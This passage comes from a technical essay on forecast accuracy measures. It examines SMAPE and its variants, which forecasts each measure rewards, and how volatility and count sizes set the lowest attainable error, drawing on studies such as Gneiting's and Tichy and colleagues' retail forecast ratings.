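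A similar calculation gives the expected score of a forecaster with some skill. It uses the fact that |A| + |F| always equals the larger of |A + F| and |A − F|. If the actual and the forecast are jointly normal with a mean of zero, the same spread and correlation r, then A + F and A − F are independent, and the expected SMAPE is

(4/π)·arctan(c) + (2c/π)·ln(1 + 1/c²), where c = √[(1 − r)/(1 + r)]

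| Correlation between actual and forecast | Mean absolute error (in standard deviations) | Expected SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 144% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 118% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 33% |

A correlation of 0.9 would be impressive in most economic forecasting, but it corresponds to a SMAPE of 72%. A reader used to SMAPEs for sales or employment levels would probably consider that forecast poor.

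On standardised data, a constant forecast of zero equals the historical average, which is a sensible forecast for a series that nobody can predict. Its SMAPE is 200%, the worst possible score and worse than that of random forecasts. Yet its mean absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations, the same as that of the forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 and well below the 1.13 of random forecasts.

The SMAPE expected from guesswork is an average over many forecasts, and the result from a short test period can differ greatly from it. Under guesswork, a single term has a standard deviation of 69 percentage points, so the mean of eight independent quarters has a standard error of about 24 points. A sector could therefore easily have a SMAPE of 120% over two years by luck.

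### Repairs and their costs

Most proposed repairs change the denominator, and the table shows three of them. The second row is the same forecast as the first in units a hundred times smaller, as when 0.1 percentage points becomes 10 basis points. The arctangent measure is an angle, and its worst value is 90°.

| Actual | Forecast | SMAPE with a tiny constant | Suilin's version | Arctangent measure (MAAPE) |
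|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 200% | 33% | 90° |
| 0 | 10 | 200% | 198% | 90° |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 67% | 63° |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 200% | 67% | 63° |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| 100 | 150 | 40% | 40% | 27° |

The simplest repair is to add a small number ε to the denominator, |A| + |F|, as *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* does. *Lost in Serialization* (2025), a study of how language models reason about graphs, sets ε at 10⁻¹². *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)*, a documentation page for the software library TorchMetrics, instead uses ε as a minimum for the denominator. (The page gives the range of the result as 0 to 1, although its formula goes up to 2.) A constant this small only makes a correct forecast of zero score 0% instead of causing a division by zero. Any other forecast for an actual value of zero still scores 200%, and *Lost in Serialization*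 notes that the measure remains sensitive when both values are close to zero.

A larger constant makes scores near zero less extreme, but it also makes them depend on the units. For a quarter with no postings and a forecast of 100, SMAPE with ε = 0.1 is 100% if the data are in thousands and 199.8% if they are in single postings. SMAPE then loses the independence from units that made it attractive for comparing sectors of different size.

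**Chen and Yang's modified SMAPE.** In the same unpublished 2004 paper, Chen and Yang also proposed msMAPE, which adds a component to the denominator. According to Chen and colleagues, this prevents zeros from inflating the score but leaves the asymmetry between high and low forecasts in place. The component's drawbacks depend on where it comes from. If an evaluator computes it from the series itself, for instance as the average distance of past values from their mean, changing the units does not change the score. If that distance is 6 thousand postings and the evaluator adds it to the average of the actual and the forecast, a forecast of 1 thousand for a quarter with no postings scores 1/6.5, or 15%, instead of 200%. But near zero, the score mostly measures the error relative to the series' usual swings rather than its level, and an evaluator can measure that directly with a scaled error.

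**Suilin's version.** Suilin devised this formula for a forecasting competition that used SMAPE. The notes on the winning approach's code, *how it works*, explain that SMAPE is a step function when the true value is zero. A neural network learns by making small changes that reduce its error, and if the actual is zero, moving the forecast from 10 to 1 does not reduce SMAPE at all. Suilin therefore trained the network on a smoother variant:

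2|A − F| / max(|A| + |F| + 0.1, 0.6)

When |A| + |F| is at most 0.5, the denominator is fixed at 0.6, so the score is proportional to the absolute error. For large values, the formula is nearly the same as SMAPE.

Other researchers have since used this training aid to measure accuracy. Bandara and colleagues applied it to one of their five datasets, the weekly electricity use of 321 Portuguese households, because it had values close to zero, and used ordinary SMAPE for the others. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* uses it for both of its datasets and praises SMAPE for giving percentages that are easy to explain to stakeholders. Below the threshold, however, Suilin's score is not a percentage of the actual value, the forecast or their average.

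Hewamalage and colleagues, who also call this version msMAPE, object that the threshold cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. The first two rows of the table show the same weakness within a single series, where changing the units moves the score from 33% to 198%. Hewamalage and colleagues also say that the measure has no theoretical foundation and that nobody has explored its statistical properties. The measure is still reasonable for counts in whole units, where a threshold of 0.5 lies between zero and one. For growth rates, the score depends on an arbitrary choice between percentages and fractions.

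Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, also calls the new variant for series with many zeros msMAPE, so at least three different formulas now share that abbreviation. The variant is meant to handle large values too, provided that actuals and forecasts are non-negative. That suits sales and job postings but excludes growth rates and standardised data, which are often negative. In *Know Your Errors!*, a commentary on the proposal, Kolassa (2025) called for forecasters to use simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in different situations. An analyst can check the 144% yardstick this way by averaging the SMAPE of a few thousand pairs of random numbers, which takes a few lines of code. The analyst would then know before making any real forecasts that 144% on standardised data means no skill.

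In 2016, Kim and Kim proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), the average of arctan(|A − F| / |A|). In *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios explain it as an angle in a right triangle whose two shorter sides are the actual value and the error. As the actual value shrinks towards zero, the percentage error grows without limit, but the angle only approaches 90° (π/2 radians).

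MAAPE handles forecasts and actuals of opposite sign better than SMAPE does. With an actual of 0.1, forecasts of 0.3 and −0.1 both miss by 0.2 and score 63°. But when the actual is exactly zero, every non-zero forecast scores 90° and a correct forecast of zero gives an undefined result, so Hewamalage and colleagues find MAAPE no more consistent at zeros than SMAPE. It also keeps MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. For a positive actual, a forecast of zero scores 45°, and only forecasts above the actual or below zero can score worse. Like the other repairs, MAAPE still depends on where the scale puts zero. A forecast of 20 °C against an actual of 22 °C scores 5.2°, but the same temperatures in kelvin score 0.4°.

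MAAPE's upper limit can also hide very large errors. Vanegas Arias and colleagues fitted ARIMA, a standard statistical model, to 6,000 series of weekly product sales, using several loss functions (the error that a model minimises during fitting). Over the eight weeks held back for testing, the models fitted with MAAPE had a mean absolute error of 319 million, against 208 for those fitted with the paper's own loss function. Their MAAPE scores were 0.638 and 0.528 radians respectively, so a mean absolute error about 1.5 million times larger raised MAAPE by only a fifth.

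The paper's own function adds two arctangent terms, one measured from a lower bound for the data and one from an upper bound. The user has to set both bounds, and the results can depend heavily on them. For Holt-Winters, another standard model, setting the bounds at each series' minimum and maximum led to a mean absolute error of about 179,000, while moving each bound out by a tenth of the range reduced it to 232. In a comparison across sectors, choosing each pair of bounds would again mean choosing the zero points from which values are measured.

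## Which forecasts SMAPE rewards

A forecast of 100 postings usually summarizes a range of possible values, some more likely than others, in one number. The number with the lowest expected error depends on the error measure, even if the forecaster knows every probability exactly.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters on a simulated, highly volatile daily asset price. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always predicts the next day's true expected value. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about 18 times lower. When each error was divided by the forecast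 instead of the actual, the optimist had the lowest average error.

The statistician lost because she reported the mean, which is the best forecast only for squared error. Gneiting then let her use the best forecast for each measure, and she matched or beat the other two on all four. For MAE she forecast the median, which was less than half the mean in this simulation, and her MAE fell to 0.86. For MAPE she forecast almost zero (10⁻¹⁰), and her MAPE was 100%, far below anyone else's.

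### The best forecast under each measure

The median is best for MAE because of a balance. Raising the forecast by one unit adds one unit of error for every outcome below it and removes one for every outcome above it, so the expected error is lowest when the outcomes on both sides are equally probable. Dividing the error by something changes how much each outcome counts in this balance:

- **MAPE** divides by the actual, so each outcome A counts in proportion to 1/A. Small outcomes count most, which pulls the best forecast down.
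- **Error divided by the forecast** has its balance point where each outcome counts in proportion to A, which pulls the best forecast up.
- **SMAPE** changes at the rate 4A/(A + F)² as the forecast F moves, so each outcome counts in proportion to A/(A + F)². Outcomes near the forecast count most, and outcomes twice as high and half as high count equally. An outcome of zero does not count at all.

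Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, describe a real competition in which the choice of measure had effects like those in Gneiting's simulation. Entrants predicted the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths from state-based violence in Africa. One of the scores, TADDA, was the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong direction, and on it a forecast of no change beat every entry. The penalty moves the best forecast towards zero. In an example distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, the best forecast under TADDA is 0.060, and even a forecast of zero has a better expected score than the mean. Most entrants had optimised their models for squared error, so their forecasts were close to the mean. Bracher and colleagues tuned a simple model's forecasts to TADDA and scored 0.363, against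 0.374 for no change. SMAPE would instead push forecasts for these data away from zero, because a forecast of no change scores 200% whenever the number of deaths changes at all.

### A sector with lognormal values

Sales, postings and prices cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way, and forecasters often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Suppose a sector's next value, A, has a median of 100 and a log-volatility of σ. A few very high values pull its mean up to 100·e^(σ²/2). MAPE weights each outcome by 1/A, which multiplies the bell curve of u = ln A by e⁻ᵘ. This moves the curve down by σ² without changing its width, so the best forecast under MAPE is 100·e^(−σ²). Weighting by A moves the curve up by the same amount.

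| Log-volatility σ | Best for MAPE | Best for MAE and SMAPE | Best for squared error | Best for error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 100 | 100.1 | 100.3 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 100 | 102 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 100 | 113 | 128 |
| 1 | 37 | 100 | 165 | 272 |

In a steady sector, the best forecast is practically the same for all the measures. The differences grow quickly with volatility, and at σ = 1 the best forecast for squared error is 4.5 times the best for MAPE. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, plots a lognormal series with a mean of about 4.5, a median of about 2.5 and a best forecast for MAPE near 1, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.1.

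The best forecast for SMAPE stays at 100, the median, because SMAPE depends only on the size of the log error, r = ln(F/A), and rises with it. A forecast of 100 centres the bell curve of r on zero. For any limit t, the probability that r lies between −t and t is the area under the curve over a strip of fixed width, which is largest when the peak is in the middle of the strip. The median therefore minimises the probability of a log error larger than t in size, for every t. Any measure that rises with the size of the log error has the same best forecast, whatever σ is.

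The argument requires a distribution that is symmetric in logs and has a single peak. If a sector is equally likely to have 100 or 400 postings, the midpoint on the log scale is 200. Forecasting 200 gives an expected SMAPE of 66.7%, while forecasting either 100 or 400 gives 60%, so SMAPE rewards choosing one of the two outcomes over forecasting the midpoint.

The next table compares three forecasts for a sector with a median of 100 and σ = 1. Each is the best possible forecast under at least one of the measures.

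| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected SMAPE | Expected MAE | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 68% | 94% | 132 | 251 |
| 100 | 113% | 70% | 113 | 226 |
| 165 | 197% | 77% | 126 | 216 |

MAPE differs most between the forecasts. A forecaster who is paid for a low MAPE can cut it from 113% to 68% by reporting 37 instead of the median, without learning anything new about the sector. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting summarises, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors.

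### Why the forecasts do not add up

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but medians do not generally add up this way. Suppose an agency forecasts ten sectors that each have a median of 100 and σ = 1. The forecasts with the best SMAPE are all 100 and sum to 1,000, which is 39% below the expected total of 1,649. The forecasts with the best MAPE would sum to 368. With σ = 0.2, the shortfall under SMAPE is only 2%.

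If five of the sectors have σ = 0.2 and five have σ = 1, the expected total is about 1,335, but the forecasts again sum to 1,000. Almost all of the 335 shortfall is in the volatile sectors. They make up 62% of the expected total but only 50% of the forecast total, so a budget divided according to the forecasts would underfund them.

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows the same problem with two series that both follow a gamma distribution, another skewed distribution for positive values. The table gives the sum of the best forecasts for each series and the best forecast for the combined series.

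| Measure | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two | Best for the total, series unrelated | Best for the total, series correlated at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 |

The gap is smaller when the series are positively correlated, because highs in one no longer offset lows in the other. The commentary concludes that squared error is the only common measure whose best forecasts add up, and that it makes little sense to demand both a minimal MAPE and sector forecasts that sum to the total. The same reasoning applies to SMAPE. This is a problem for median forecasts only when they are added up across sectors.

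### Counts and zeros

The incentives become stranger when the values are small whole numbers. Suppose the number of postings in a tiny sector follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and a correct forecast of zero scores 0%.

| Forecast | Expected SMAPE, average of 0.5 postings | Expected SMAPE, average of 1 posting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 126% |
| 0.5 | 153% | 132% |
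| 1 | 128% | 94% |
| 2 | 142% | 102% |

With an average of half a posting per quarter, a forecast of zero gets the best SMAPE and a forecast of the true average gets the worst in the column. About 61% of quarters have no postings, and those quarters alone add 121 points to the SMAPE of any forecast above zero. With an average of one posting, only 37% of quarters have no postings, and a forecast of one is best.

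If a share p of the periods has a value of zero, always forecasting zero gives a SMAPE of 200% × (1 − p), while any positive forecast gives at least 200% × p. Forecasting zero is therefore best in every series where more than half the values are zero, however large the others are. For Poisson counts, it is best up to an average of about 0.76, at which 47% of the periods are zero. Forty sectors that average half a posting each per quarter would have 20 postings in total in a typical quarter, but the forecasts with the best SMAPE would sum to zero.

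The result depends on how the evaluator treats a correct forecast of zero. If the software leaves those quarters out, a forecaster who always predicts zero is scored only on quarters with postings and gets 200%. Always predicting one still scores 128%, so it becomes the better choice.

SMAPE also never favours a fractional forecast for counts. Plotted against the logarithm of the forecast, each SMAPE term has a sharp corner where the forecast equals the actual value, and it flattens as the forecast moves away on either side. Between two neighbouring whole numbers the expected score has no corners and is concave, so its lowest point is always at a whole number. An average of 0.5 is useful to a planner with many small sectors, but forecasters scored on SMAPE have a reason not to report it.

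MAE has a milder version of this problem. The median of a Poisson distribution is zero when the mean is below about 0.69, so zero is then the best forecast for MAE too, and *Error measures* warns that minimising MAE can bias forecasts of counts. Rostami-Tabar gives the example of products that go weeks between sales, for which a constant forecast of zero has an excellent MAE but is of no use to the business.

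### How common measures rank forecasters on sparse series

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, tested several error measures on simulated demand with many zeros. They ranked three methods with each measure. Exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past demand, with more weight on recent periods. Croston's method separately smooths the size of non-zero demands and the gaps between them, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. The third method always forecasts zero. They took it as an axiom that Croston's method is best and the zero forecast worst, and called a measure unreliable if it gave any other order.

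In one test, demand occurred in 20% of periods and was nearly always a single unit. The zero forecast had a median absolute error of zero and an MAE of 0.201, compared with 0.318 for Croston's method and 0.321 for smoothing. Smoothing scored slightly better than Croston's method on a MAPE that skips periods without demand. Among the measures that use the size of the errors, only mean squared error gave the expected order. On real data from 2,202 spare parts, the zero forecast again had the lowest MAE relative to a naive forecast, at 0.623, compared with 0.971 for the best version of Croston's method.

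Prestwich and colleagues list SMAPE but do not test it, though its scores in the 20% case follow from the formula. Always forecasting zero would score 40%, while the other two methods, whose forecasts are always above zero, would score at least 160%. SMAPE would therefore rank the useless zero forecast ahead of the others by a much wider margin than MAE does.

The axiom makes some of the other evidence weaker than it looks. In another test, demand was always 0 or 1 and came in streaks, with a 30% chance of switching from one period to the next. Smoothing had a lower mean squared error (0.245) than Croston's method (0.264), which Prestwich and colleagues counted as a failure of the measure. But smoothing really did predict the next period better, because it follows recent demand, which is informative when demand comes in streaks. An ideal forecaster would predict 0.7 after a period with demand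 and 0.3 after one without, for a mean squared error of 0.21.

Prestwich and colleagues propose comparing forecasts with the underlying average demand, here 0.5, instead of the actual demand. On that measure the ideal forecaster would score 0.04, worse than smoothing (0.028) and Croston's method (0.013). The study is good evidence against using MAE or a MAPE that skips zeros on sparse series when the user needs the average demand, but it is poor evidence against squared error.

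### Whether to keep using SMAPE

Kolassa (2026) accepts that SMAPE at first looks better suited than MAPE to sparse counts, but argues that its other properties undo this advantage. SMAPE is fixed at 200% when the actual is zero, and it rewards whole-number forecasts for count data. If the series is sparse enough, it rewards a forecast of zero, which is typically useless. He concludes that SMAPE "should not be used". Zero can be the best forecast only if the evaluator makes an exception to the fixed 200% and gives a correct forecast of zero a low score.

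The lognormal table suggests why many uses of SMAPE can fairly be called "unnecessary or dangerous". In steady sectors, SMAPE rewards nearly the same forecast as every other measure and adds little to MAPE. Where the measures diverge, SMAPE will mislead users who need expected values or totals, and in sparse series it will mislead almost any user.

Most reasons for keeping SMAPE, such as that stakeholders understand percentages, concern ease of reporting. Even *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, which favours SMAPE for reporting, found no measure superior to all the others on its two statistical and two user-oriented criteria. The theoretical derivation by Kreinovich and colleagues does not address which forecast has the lowest expected score.

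The best argument for SMAPE is that, for positive values well away from zero, it removes MAPE's reward for forecasting too low. If outcomes are lognormal with median 100 and σ = 1, the best forecast is 100 under SMAPE and 37 under MAPE. SMAPE is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a typical value for each sector and whose sectors have thousands of postings. Even then, its advantage over the mean absolute log error is mainly familiarity, because log error rewards the same forecast in the lognormal case and does not level off for very large misses as SMAPE does.

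Gneiting's remedy works for any measure. The evaluator should either announce the measure before forecasters submit anything or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean, and use a measure that rewards it. Otherwise, forecasters can score worse just because they reported a different summary. In the volatile lognormal sector, for example, a perfectly informed forecaster has an expected SMAPE of 77% when reporting the mean and 70% when reporting the median.

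## How volatility sets the lowest error a forecaster can reach

Even a forecaster who knows every probability makes errors, because the outcome is uncertain. The lowest expected error anyone can reach is what this forecaster gets by reporting the best forecast for the chosen error measure. A real forecaster's expected error is that minimum plus any error added by getting the distribution wrong.

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, derives this split for log loss, which depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. One part of the expected loss depends only on the data and on what the forecaster knows when making the forecast, and the other comes from the method. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) concludes that a more complex model can reduce only the second part.

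### The minimum for a lognormal sector

The best SMAPE forecast for a lognormal sector is the median, so the log error r follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each SMAPE term is 2·tanh(|r|/2), so the best attainable SMAPE is the average of

2·tanh(σ|Z|/2)

where Z is a standard normal variable. For small σ, this is almost exactly σ times the average of |Z|. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), or 0.798, so the best attainable SMAPE is roughly 0.8σ. Keeping the next term of the series gives 0.798σ(1 − σ²/6), which is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point up to σ = 0.5.

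| Log-volatility σ | 0.798σ | Best attainable SMAPE | Best attainable MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 16.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 68% |

The best attainable MAPE is exactly 2Φ(σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −σ and σ. The same formula gives the best attainable MAE divided by the mean. The three measures therefore have almost the same minimum, but in a volatile sector a forecaster has to report a much lower number to reach it for MAPE than for the other two.

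### Two sectors compared with their minimum

Suppose a steady sector (σ = 0.05) has a SMAPE of 12% and a volatile one (σ = 0.2) has a SMAPE of 18%. The volatile sector's forecasts are closer to the best attainable, even though its SMAPE is higher. Its error is only 1.1 times its minimum of 15.9%, while the steady sector's is three times its minimum of 4.0%. Better methods could remove up to 8 points of error in the steady sector but only about 2 in the volatile one.

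Over eight independent quarters, chance alone gives a perfect forecaster's SMAPE a standard error of about 4 points in the volatile sector and 1 point in the steady one. A perfect forecaster could easily score 18% in the volatile sector, but 12% in the steady sector is more than seven standard errors above the minimum. The analyst also has to estimate σ, and an estimate from 16 past quarters has a standard error of about 18%. An error of that size in either direction would put the ratio of SMAPE to its minimum between 1.0 and 1.4 for the volatile sector and between 2.5 and 3.7 for the steady one. The conclusion still holds, but the second digit of such a ratio is unreliable.

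σ has to match the forecast horizon. If a sector's level moves by independent random steps each quarter, σ grows with the square root of the horizon. A σ of 0.05 one quarter ahead becomes 0.14 eight quarters ahead, and the best attainable SMAPE rises from 4.0% to 11%. The steady sector's SMAPE of 12% would then be poor for a forecast one quarter ahead but close to the best attainable for one eight quarters ahead.

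### Counts

For counts, a sector's size affects the lowest attainable error even if nothing else about the sector changes. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If daily sales follow this distribution, they typically vary by about 10 units, or 10%, for a product that averages 100 units a day, and by 100% for one that averages a single unit.

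When sales follow a Poisson distribution whose mean λ is a whole number, the best forecast for MAE is λ, and the expected absolute error divided by the mean is 2·P(A = λ), twice the probability that actual sales A equal the mean. With a mean of 1, the probability of exactly one sale is 36.8%, so even the best forecast has an expected absolute error of 74% of the mean. *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions* (2026) traces the corresponding formula for the binomial distribution to De Moivre.

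| Poisson mean | Lowest MAE as % of the mean | Best attainable SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 25% | 26% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

An error of 20% would therefore be 2.5 times the minimum for a product that sells 100 units a day, but no forecaster could consistently reach it for a product that sells 10. For a sector with a million postings, the Poisson minimum is 0.08%. If such a sector has a σ of 0.05, almost all of its volatility comes from events that affect many employers at once, such as a recession.

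Adding series together lowers the relative error for the same reason. If 100 products each sell an average of one unit a day, independently of one another, the best attainable error is 74% for each product but 8% for their total. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, illustrates this with five neighbours, two of whom will buy a sweater. If a forecaster names the first two and the last two buy instead, the forecast is wrong about four of the five people but exactly right about the total. The chapter also notes that a competitor may report better accuracy simply because it operates on a larger scale.

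### Precision scaling and the naïve scaling trap

*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *precision scaling* for the way error measures on counts depend on the size of the forecast, and *naïve scaling trap* for mistaking this effect for a difference in forecast quality. All five authors work for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software to retailers and has filed patent applications on their method.

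One test used daily sales from M5, a retail forecasting competition, covering 853,720 combinations of product, store and day. For each combination, an average sales rate was drawn that could plausibly have produced the actual sales under a Poisson distribution. These rates are not real forecasts, because they use the outcomes, but by construction they are equally good in every department. The usual measures still show large differences between departments.

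| Department | Mean daily sales | MAE | MAE as % of mean sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

A manager would try to improve the food forecasts after looking at MAE, or start with the hobbies forecasts after looking at percentage errors, even though neither department has a problem.

Adjusting for each department's average sales would not be enough. A Poisson count with a mean of 2.45 has a minimum error of 50%, but Foods 3 reaches 37% because it combines a few fast sellers with many slow ones. Tichy and colleagues therefore group individual forecasts by predicted value, usually with about five groups for each tenfold increase, and compare each group with the Poisson minimum for that value. Forecasts for the same product, such as apples, can fall into different groups depending on the place and day.

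Forecasts have to be sorted by predicted value, because sorting them by actual sales would make good forecasts look biased. Suppose a product sells 10 units a day on average and the forecast is always 10. The forecast is too low on every day with sales of 15 or more and too high on every day with sales of 5 or fewer.

### Grades for imperfect forecasts

Real forecasts rarely reach the Poisson minimum, so Tichy and colleagues grade them by how far they fall short. For each grade, the table shows the allowed variance of actual sales when the forecast is 10, and the allowed ratio of mean forecast to mean sales.

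| Grade | Variance at a forecast of 10 | Bias factor |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (Poisson) | 10 | 1.0 |
| Excellent | 18 | 1.015 |
| Good | 26 | 1.03 |
| OK | 37 | 1.07 |
| Fair | 48 | 1.2 |
| Insufficient | 73 | 2 |
| Unacceptable | 136 | 4 |

For other forecast values μ, the allowed variance is μ + f·μ^γ, where f sets the grade. An exponent γ of 1 corresponds to extra noise that is independent from one sale to the next, and an exponent of 2 to noise that moves all sales together, like an unexpectedly busy day. Tichy and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise. The choice matters for fast sellers. At a forecast of 100, the "good" grade allows a standard deviation of 25 units with γ = 1.5, 16 with γ = 1 and 41 with γ = 2, compared with 10 for a Poisson distribution. The main support for 1.5 is that several real forecasts follow the resulting curves closely, and Tichy and colleagues say they would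 welcome a better theoretical explanation.

They measure the noise with a ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. For a single-number forecast, this score equals the absolute error. They normalise it by dividing by mean sales. They then rate each group from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect) and average the ratings, weighted by the number of forecasts, to get the overall rating.

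On the M5 data, the machine-learning model LightGBM had an overall rating of 66%, compared with 57% for averaging the last 28 days by weekday, 41% for repeating yesterday's sales, and 16% for forecasting the same number for every product. Repeating yesterday's sales was almost unbiased overall, with a bias factor of 1.0001, but its forecasts were too high after unusually busy days and too low after days without sales. Its bias rating for the separate groups was only 37%.

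The ratings also reversed the order of two departments. LightGBM's error was lower in Foods 3 (57% of mean sales) than in Household 1 (66%), but Household 1 had the better rating, at 76% compared with 65% for Foods 3. Hobbies 2 had a rating of 63%, and its forecasts were about 14% too low on average.

### The results at Sainsbury's

Tichy and colleagues then rated the forecasts that Blue Yonder supplies to Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain. The data cover more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day in October 2023, all forecast one day ahead. The researchers left out unsold items with a forecast of 20 or more, reasoning that these must have been out of stock.

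| Product group | Sales per item, relative to average | MAE | MAE as % of mean sales | Noise rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 200% | 1.72 | 37% | 89% |
| Ambient (non-perishable) | 75% | 1.01 | 58% | 80% |
| Non-food | 29% | 0.50 | 75% | 79% |

The percentage error for non-food was twice as high as for fresh products, mostly because non-food products sold more slowly. At the same predicted value, fresh products still had slightly better forecasts than the other groups. The ratings are more useful than the raw errors because they show where forecasts could improve. They also highlighted the fastest-selling ambient products, whose errors were unusually high.

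The overall noise rating was 85%, and Tichy and colleagues conclude that Blue Yonder's model outperforms the M5 models. The comparison is weak. The Sainsbury's forecasts were for the next day, while LightGBM predicted up to 28 days ahead, so some of the advantage probably comes from an easier task. Blue Yonder also chose the grades used to rate its own product.

Tichy (2024), in *Forecasting Performance Objectives*, makes a stronger claim about the same forecasts. Forecasts of around 1,000 units had a normalised score of 5% and forecasts of around one unit had 60%, but he considers the difference in quality marginal because both are close to the Poisson limit. This is inconsistent with the Poisson distribution, under which a perfect forecast would score about 1.8% at 1,000 units and 52% at one unit. The fast sellers therefore had almost three times the minimum error, and the slow sellers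 about 1.15 times. The two groups are similar in quality only when judged by the curve for "excellent", which allows a standard deviation of 95 units at a forecast of 1,000, compared with 32 for a Poisson distribution.

### When the reference distribution is wrong

The Poisson distribution is a good model if many customers each have a small, independent chance of buying one unit. At Sainsbury's, 87.5% of items are bought singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes. Multi-unit purchases raise the variance by at least 16%, which raises the lowest attainable error for fast sellers by about 8%. In a hardware shop, a customer who renovates a bathroom may buy hundreds of tiles after weeks without a sale. Tichy and colleagues say that the Poisson assumption is clearly unsuitable there.

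Errors can also fall below the Poisson minimum. When a shop runs out of stock, recorded sales miss the peaks in demand, so the forecast looks more accurate than it was. The minimum also need not apply to quantities that carry over from one period to the next. A sector with 10,000 employees would have a minimum error of 0.8% if employment were a fresh Poisson count each quarter, but if hardly anyone joins or leaves, a forecast of no change will have a much smaller error.

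In a commentary published with Tichy's article, Stefan de Kok, who runs a forecasting company, argues that the Poisson curve should be labelled "Estimated Best" instead of "Perfect". He adds that sales volume is only one influence on difficulty. A product that sells 100 units on rare, irregular days is much harder to forecast than one that sells 100 every day, but both fall into the same group if the forecast for those days is 100. De Kok calls the other grades arbitrary and would replace them with a range from a naive forecast to the estimated best. He still considers the article's method the first good way he has seen to compare traditional error measures across product groups.

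The lognormal minimum has a similar weakness, because the analyst has to estimate σ from past data. The obvious method is to fit a forecasting model and measure its errors, but if the model misses a pattern, the estimate of σ will be too high and the forecasts will look closer to perfect than they are. In the extreme case, the analyst estimates σ from the forecaster's own errors, and the ratio is about 1 however bad the forecasts are.

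Some forecasters doubt that anyone can find the lowest possible error. Morlidge, in *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, quotes John Boylan's argument that there are endless possible methods, and a series may look difficult only because nobody has tried the right one. Morlidge estimates the minimum from the errors of a naive forecast, which are about 1.4 times the smallest possible errors when a series has no trend or pattern.

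Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, estimate the minimum achievable error on a series as the lowest error that any of five neural networks reached. They trained all five on each of 940 series, for 4,700 models in total. This method requires no assumption about the distribution, but the estimate is too high if all five models miss the same pattern.

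### Volatile series that are easy to forecast

Practitioners often judge how hard a series is to forecast by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This measure counts all movements, including predictable ones. *The "avoidability" of forecast error (Part 2)* (2013), a post on the blog of the software company SAS, argues that a series with a very low coefficient is easy to forecast, but one with a high coefficient isn't necessarily hard, because the variation may just be a recurring seasonal pattern.

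Suppose a sector has around 50,000 postings in each of the first three quarters and 250,000 in the fourth, with a log-volatility of 0.05 around this pattern. Its coefficient of variation is 87%, and always predicting the yearly average of 100,000 gives a SMAPE of about 71%. But the best attainable SMAPE is only 4.0%, and repeating the value from the same quarter last year gives 5.6%, so the sector counts as steady in the sense used here.

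How predictable a series is also depends on what the forecaster knows. Catt gives the example of a monthly series that depends on the previous month and the same month a year earlier. Compared with forecasting the long-run average, knowing only the latest value lowers the typical error by about 13% one month ahead, hardly at all six months ahead, and about 40% twelve months ahead. A forecaster who has the past year's values can also achieve the 40% reduction six months ahead. An analyst who estimated the minimum error from the latest value alone would wrongly conclude that the six-month forecast could not be improved.

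A trend or slow drift can also raise the coefficient of variation without making the next value hard to predict. If a monthly index doubles over several years in steps of about 1%, its values are spread widely around their mean, but each value is close to the one before. Morlidge makes this point about series whose successive values are strongly correlated.

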